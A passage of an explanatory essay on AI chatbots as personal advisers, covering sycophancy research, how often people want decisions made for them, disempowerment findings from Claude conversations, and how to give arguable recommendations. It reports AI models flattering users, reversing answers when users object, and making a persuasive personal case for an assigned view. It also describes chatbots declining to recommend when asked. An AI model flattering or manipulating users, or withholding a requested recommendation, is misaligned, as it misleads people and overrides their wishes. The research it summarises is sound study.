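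The company then tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Each model had to continue the conversation as though it had written the earlier replies, which made it harder to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts to someone were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, but Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, although the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic changed many things between the two versions, so it does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

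Telling a model not to flatter is less reliable. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates, and found that such an instruction could make them more sycophantic. According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that a model was more critical when it had to begin its reply with "wait a minute". But a user with a year's savings and a good offer may deserve encouragement.

A more targeted remedy is to ask for the other side. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and took less account of their point of view. If the start-up user complains that their manager blocks everything, the chatbot could ask, "How would your manager explain those decisions?" The user may remember that the manager turned down two proposals for lack of money and approved a third. If nobody else is involved, the chatbot can ask for the best case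 for the option the user likes less. These questions could reveal missing facts, though the experiments did not test whether they reduce flattery.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' own remedies for flattery, including asking "What am I overlooking?" One user asks questions that don't hint at the preferred answer and also leaves out personal context. Hiding the preferred answer makes sense, but someone who also leaves out relevant facts, such as their savings when asking about money, will get generic advice.

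Asking early may help too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research in which models became more sycophantic as users moved from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. A chatbot would therefore do well to ask about values before the user states a leaning, when it has less idea which answer would please them and they have less reason to pick values that justify a particular choice.

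The question should also leave both options open. "What would you most want from your work over the next two years?" is better than "What draws you to the start-up?" If the user has said they are leaving, the chatbot can ask what would have to be true for staying to be the better choice. The user can also ask again in new conversations without mentioning the decision, to see whether mentioning it swayed the advice.

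## What if someone wants to be told what to do?

After weeks of comparing the two jobs, the start-up user may write, "I'm sick of thinking about this. Just tell me what to do." A chatbot that replies with another question about values, or with a balanced list of pros and cons, turns down a clear request. Sometimes the chatbot's maker wants it to decline, as when OpenAI said ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer about a break-up. But many people want someone else to decide, and they may have good reasons.

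### How many people want someone else to decide?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In 2002 the General Social Survey, which covers a representative sample of Americans, asked 2,765 people how they liked to make medical decisions. Nearly all of them (96%) wanted doctors to offer choices and ask for their opinions, yet 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Those two groups must overlap:

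$$96\% + 52\% - 100\% = 48\%$$

At least 48% of people wanted the doctor to ask what they thought before making the decision. Someone who says "just tell me" may therefore still welcome a question or two. The wish to defer weakens the claim that a good adviser leaves the decision to the person much more than it weakens the claim that a good adviser asks questions.

Patients' preferences about their role in medical decisions vary a lot between groups. In 63% of the 115 studies reviewed in *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors. Among 304 people with high blood pressure in *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment*, 60% wanted a passive role and only 13% wanted to decide alone. Among 71 kidney transplant patients in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*,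 8% wanted a passive role and 48% an active one. Transplant patients have often managed their illness for years, which may explain some of the difference. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73% of those surveyed wanted someone else to take responsibility for decisions about life-sustaining treatment, and they named doctors and relatives equally often.

People in the same situation also disagree about whether they want a recommendation. In one study, 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients watched two videos of a doctor discussing whether to limit life support. The videos differed only in that the doctor gave a recommendation in one of them. According to Medical Xpress (2009), 56% preferred the video with the recommendation, 42% the one without, and 2% had no preference. One intensive care specialist said the result had changed his practice, because he had assumed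 that almost all families would want a recommendation.

Doctors can also overestimate how much patients want to decide for themselves. *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference* found that 29% of patients with a blood cancer that had stabilized wanted the doctor to make the final decision after considering their views. The doctors' second most common belief was that patients wanted to make the final decision themselves.

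Outside medicine, *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) compared four kinds of advice: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, information about the options, and a suggestion about how to decide. The Psychologist reports that people generally wanted information, and welcomed "go for option X" mainly in particular circumstances, such as when they had asked an expert for it. The start-up user has asked, but it is less clear whether a chatbot counts as an expert on their life.

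Some people would hand over the whole task. After playing a negotiation game with three kinds of AI help, 107 participants in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) said they would choose an adviser next time, 47 a delegate that negotiated for them, and 37 a coach, even though the delegate produced the best results overall. One participant who chose the delegate explained, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

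### Requests that hand over a judgment

Cheng and colleagues' *LLMs as Oracles* sorts personal requests by how much of the judgment the user hands over. For each of four tasks, the paper describes one role in which the model makes the judgment and another in which it helps the user make their own. The table illustrates these roles with questions the start-up user might ask.

| Task | Model supplies the judgment | Model helps the user judge |
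|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Does my manager want me gone?" | Contextualizer: "What else could explain how my manager is acting?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to leave mid-project?" | Deliberator: "What would make leaving now fair or unfair?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and where could each lead?" |
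| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Make my letter warmer." |

The researchers then tested whether people hand over more judgments to an AI than to a person. They asked 520 Americans to discuss a decision they were unsure about with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. The "participant" was one of the same three AI models playing a human. People handed over a judgment in 20.0% of their messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human. Most of the gap came from requests for a decision.

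The study compared the AI with a stranger, and few people would ask a stranger on the internet to make a career decision for them. The gap might shrink or reverse if the other person were a doctor, a mentor or an old friend. The models also wrote differently when playing a human, which could have affected what people asked next.

People may not notice how often they hand judgments over to AI. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that analysed the chat histories of 52 regular users, covering about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages that handed over a judgment rose over the period. Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the roles by how often they used them, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth when it was the most common, and "deliberator" second when it was second to last.

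After seeing their results, 24 of the 52 said they wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own view. Another 22 leaned towards being helped, and six towards being told. 23 said they currently used AI more than they would like, and 25 said their use was about right.

These answers may overstate how much people dislike deferring. The tool had just shown participants how often they used AI in a way it unflatteringly labelled "Tell me what to think or do", and one participant "felt a little gross" about it. All 52 were also regular users willing to upload their chat histories. But the label is less likely to explain the mismatch between what people reported and what they did, because they ranked the roles before they saw any results.

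### The case for letting people defer

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) points out that people often want to delegate choices about health or retirement plans because they are short of time or know their own biases. He argues that an institution that forces them to choose anyway may be paternalistic. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refuses to recommend anything, on the grounds that only the user can decide, overrules the user's decision to delegate.

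Deciding is also a burden. Sunstein thinks the right answer depends largely on the costs of making decisions and the costs of errors. Write *D* for what it costs the user to decide, *E*<sub>self</sub> for what they can expect to lose through their own mistakes, and *E*<sub>adviser</sub> for what they can expect to lose through the adviser's. Deferring is then the better choice if

$$E_{\text{adviser}} < E_{\text{self}} + D$$

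Suppose someone needs a phone contract. Comparing contracts would take an evening, which they value at $40, and they would still end up paying about $20 more than necessary. If the chatbot's choice would cost $50 more than the best contract, they should still let it choose, because choosing for themselves would leave them about $60 worse off.

The start-up decision is different because a mistake would do far more harm. A chatbot that doesn't know about the user's savings, children or contract could easily make a worse choice than the user would, even if the user hates having to decide. Each useful question lowers *E*<sub>adviser</sub>, so a user who wants to defer has more reason to answer questions.

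A third argument is that advisers fail people by keeping their opinions to themselves. *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy* (1996), by Quill and Brody, criticizes what it calls the "independent choice" model, in which doctors present options and odds but withhold their own experience and recommendations. They argue that this model confuses autonomy with independence and wrongly assumes that a doctor's influence always leaves the patient less free. A patient can still say no after hearing "I'd have the operation, and here's why." If the doctor gives only survival rates, the patient has to work out alone what an experienced doctor already knows, and may feel abandoned.

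This argument is strongest when the adviser has relevant experience, as a surgeon does after seeing hundreds of patients recover from an operation. A chatbot is trained on a great deal of writing about start-ups, but it hasn't seen how things turned out for the people it advised, so it withholds less by not recommending a choice. It can still explain, for example, what tends to go wrong with share options, and it has no reason to present both choices as equally sensible if one looks better.

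### Does deferring to AI weaken people's judgment?

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most detailed evidence on the risks. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A single transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude to rate each conversation.

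Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Some users asked what to say at every step of a romance and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged. A few came back and said that a message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message won't return to tell Claude.

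The 8% figure doesn't measure how often people were harmed, because the researchers' scale gave a moderate rating to conversations in which someone regularly handed over significant decisions, whether or not the results suited them. Someone who asked Claude to settle several family arguments and was glad of the answers could count towards it, along with someone who lost a friend by following Claude's advice. The researchers say that deferring is not in itself disempowering.

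It's hard to tell those two people apart from user ratings. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were lower than average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but by then they had usually sent the message.

In a test of training methods, the researchers' automated grader sometimes classified two replies differently even though they gave identical advice, because one had added something like "but you know best". Anyone who judges advice by how an adviser gives it could make the same mistake. Those words are easy to add, and they don't make a user any freer if the advice before them is just as forceful.

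None of this shows that people's judgment gets worse as they use AI, since neither study measured how well people decided before and after months of deferring to it. Cheng and colleagues worry that it will, because people who always get a quick verdict lose practice at living with uncertainty and reaching their own view. *Who's in Charge?* also notes that people don't always lose power when they lose a skill. People who use GPS can't navigate by the stars, and few of them mind. Working out what you care about is harder to give up safely, because without it you can't tell whether the advice is leading to something you want.

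A chatbot's manner may affect how much people defer to it. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. People asked the AI to make a judgment for them in 5.4% of messages to the agreeable AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but an AI that always takes a side seems to encourage people to ask it for verdicts, even when it sides against them.

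### Would everyone make the same choices?

If millions of people defer to a few chatbots, their choices may become more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared real choices by 1,000 Facebook users with the choices AI agents made for them. The agents favoured popular options, which made people's choices less distinctive. The paper argues that a personalized agent can reduce the variety in one person's choices even further, because it keeps picking what that person usually picks. Choices on social media are minor, but the same pattern could matter in a career. A chatbot may recommend another safe job to someone who has always chosen safe jobs, just when they are ready for a change.

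Similarity is not bad in itself, since it would be good if everyone stopped smoking. The danger is that people make the same mistake together. Suppose 1,000 people face much the same decision, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If they decide separately, about 100 will be wrong, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5$$

so the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they all follow one adviser that has a 10% chance of being wrong for everyone, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. This matters most when mistakes add up, for example if thousands of people train for the same job and then can't find work.

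Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity at once, and they think that arguments about agency count both for and against the practice. But they mainly discuss algorithms that decide who gets an opportunity, whereas the start-up user is choosing whether to take one.

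People can defer to a chatbot without all getting the same result if they still make the choices that matter to them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of software developers, found that developers' own choices stayed diverse, while those they left to the model converged on common defaults. If the same is true of advice, a user who says "I care more about time with my children than about money" and then asks for a recommendation is less likely to get the standard answer than one who says only "you decide". If a user doesn't say what matters to them, the chatbot can ask.

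### When questions and lists of options do harm

A person with the worst headache of their life, which began a minute ago, needs to hear "call an ambulance now". Questions can wait until help is on the way, unless the answer would change whom to call. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis, because trying to empower someone could delay the help they need. That reason applies even when people want a say in the decision, as many do in emergencies. In *Translation and cultural adaption of the control preference scale*, a Danish study, sharing the decision was the most popular choice in every hospital setting, including the emergency department, where only 22% preferred a passive role.

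Clear mistakes also call for a direct answer. Suppose the start-up user plans to resign this afternoon, but the start-up has only made its offer over the phone. A list of pros ("you'd show commitment") and cons ("the offer isn't in writing") would make this look like a matter of taste. The adviser should tell the user to wait for the signed contract. Users have the final say on what they value, but they can be wrong about whether an offer made over the phone protects them.

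Exhausted users are harder to advise. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants said that under stress they tended to let AI decide for them, and went back to working things out for themselves when life calmed down. Someone who has been up for three nights with a sick child may be unable to answer "What would you most want from your work over the next two years?" and is also less likely to notice bad advice. An adviser can postpone the decision without making it for them by recommending a small step that keeps both options open: "Don't decide tonight. Ask them for an extension until Friday. I'll draft the email."

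Finally, the options may not be close. If option A does at least as well as option B on everything the person might care about, then, with the weights *w* and scores *s* used earlier to compare two operations,

$$\sum_i w_i\, s_i(A) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\, s_i(B) \quad \text{for all } w_i \ge 0$$

If the start-up offers less pay, longer hours, duller work and no shares, and the user can't name anything it does better, no set of values could make it the better choice. Asking them to rank pay against interest would be a waste of time. A table with three points on each side would be worse, because it would make a poor offer look reasonable.

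All four cases depend on the adviser judging the situation correctly. A chatbot that is too quick to see a clear mistake will tell people to stay in jobs they have good reason to leave. The user might want the "duller work" because it would give them a quieter life after an illness. The adviser can check its judgment by asking what a sensible person would have to value to choose the other option. If it can think of something plausible, the choice probably depends on the user's values.

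### A recommendation the user can argue with

An adviser doesn't have to choose between giving orders and refusing to answer. It can recommend an option, explain why, state what it is assuming, and say what would change its mind. After one question about savings, it might tell the start-up user:

"I'd stay in your job for now. You have four months' rent saved, and the new company has cash for eight months. I'm assuming you have no other income and that your current job is bearable. I'd take the offer if they'll hold it until their next funding round closes, or if your partner could cover the rent."

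That is a plain answer, and a user who wants only that can stop after the first sentence. The other sentences let the user correct it. If the job is making them ill, for example, they can see that the recommendation rests on a false assumption. The conditions also give them a next step, which is to ask the start-up about the funding round tomorrow.

There is some evidence that people want reasons as well as recommendations. Dalal and Bonaccio advise anyone who makes a recommendation to include information with it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people chose between AI advisers that differed in what they recommended and why. They more often chose one that appealed to their values but recommended a different decision from the one they favoured. They may have wanted to hear the best case for the alternative. This suggests a recommendation can be useful even to someone who won't follow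 it, though choosing an adviser in an experiment is easier than hearing unwelcome advice about your own job.

Giving reasons also makes a recommendation more persuasive, and an AI may give them mainly to persuade. Rahman and colleagues' AI made a personal case for whichever ranking it had been given. Users have some protection if the AI says what would change its recommendation. They can then say, for example, that their partner will cover the rent, and see whether the advice changes.

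Another difficulty is that people who want a decision often want a short answer. *Remembered as Brief* tested chatbots on 20 choices that depended on the user's values. With nothing relevant in memory, the models recommended an option without explaining the tradeoff in at most 3% of answers. This rose to between 3% and 38%, depending on the model, when memory included a preference for short answers, and to between 15% and 55% when users asked the model to keep it simple. The exact rates are uncertain with only 20 scenarios, but the models often seem to leave out the drawbacks when asked for fewer words. A short answer can still include them, as in "Stay for now: you'd miss out on the shares, but your rent would be safe."

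Of the people who watched the life-support videos, 42% preferred no recommendation, so an adviser should check before giving one to someone who hasn't asked. Asking "Would it help if I told you what I'd do?" is enough. The adviser doesn't need to ask the start-up user, who has already said they want a recommendation.

How firmly the adviser recommends something should depend on how far apart the options are. If they are nearly equal, the adviser should say so and pick one anyway, because someone worn out by a close decision loses little by taking either. The user may also learn what they want from how they react to the pick. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they already wanted. A user who feels disappointed on reading "I'd stay" has learned something that a direct question about values might have missed, and they can tell the adviser.
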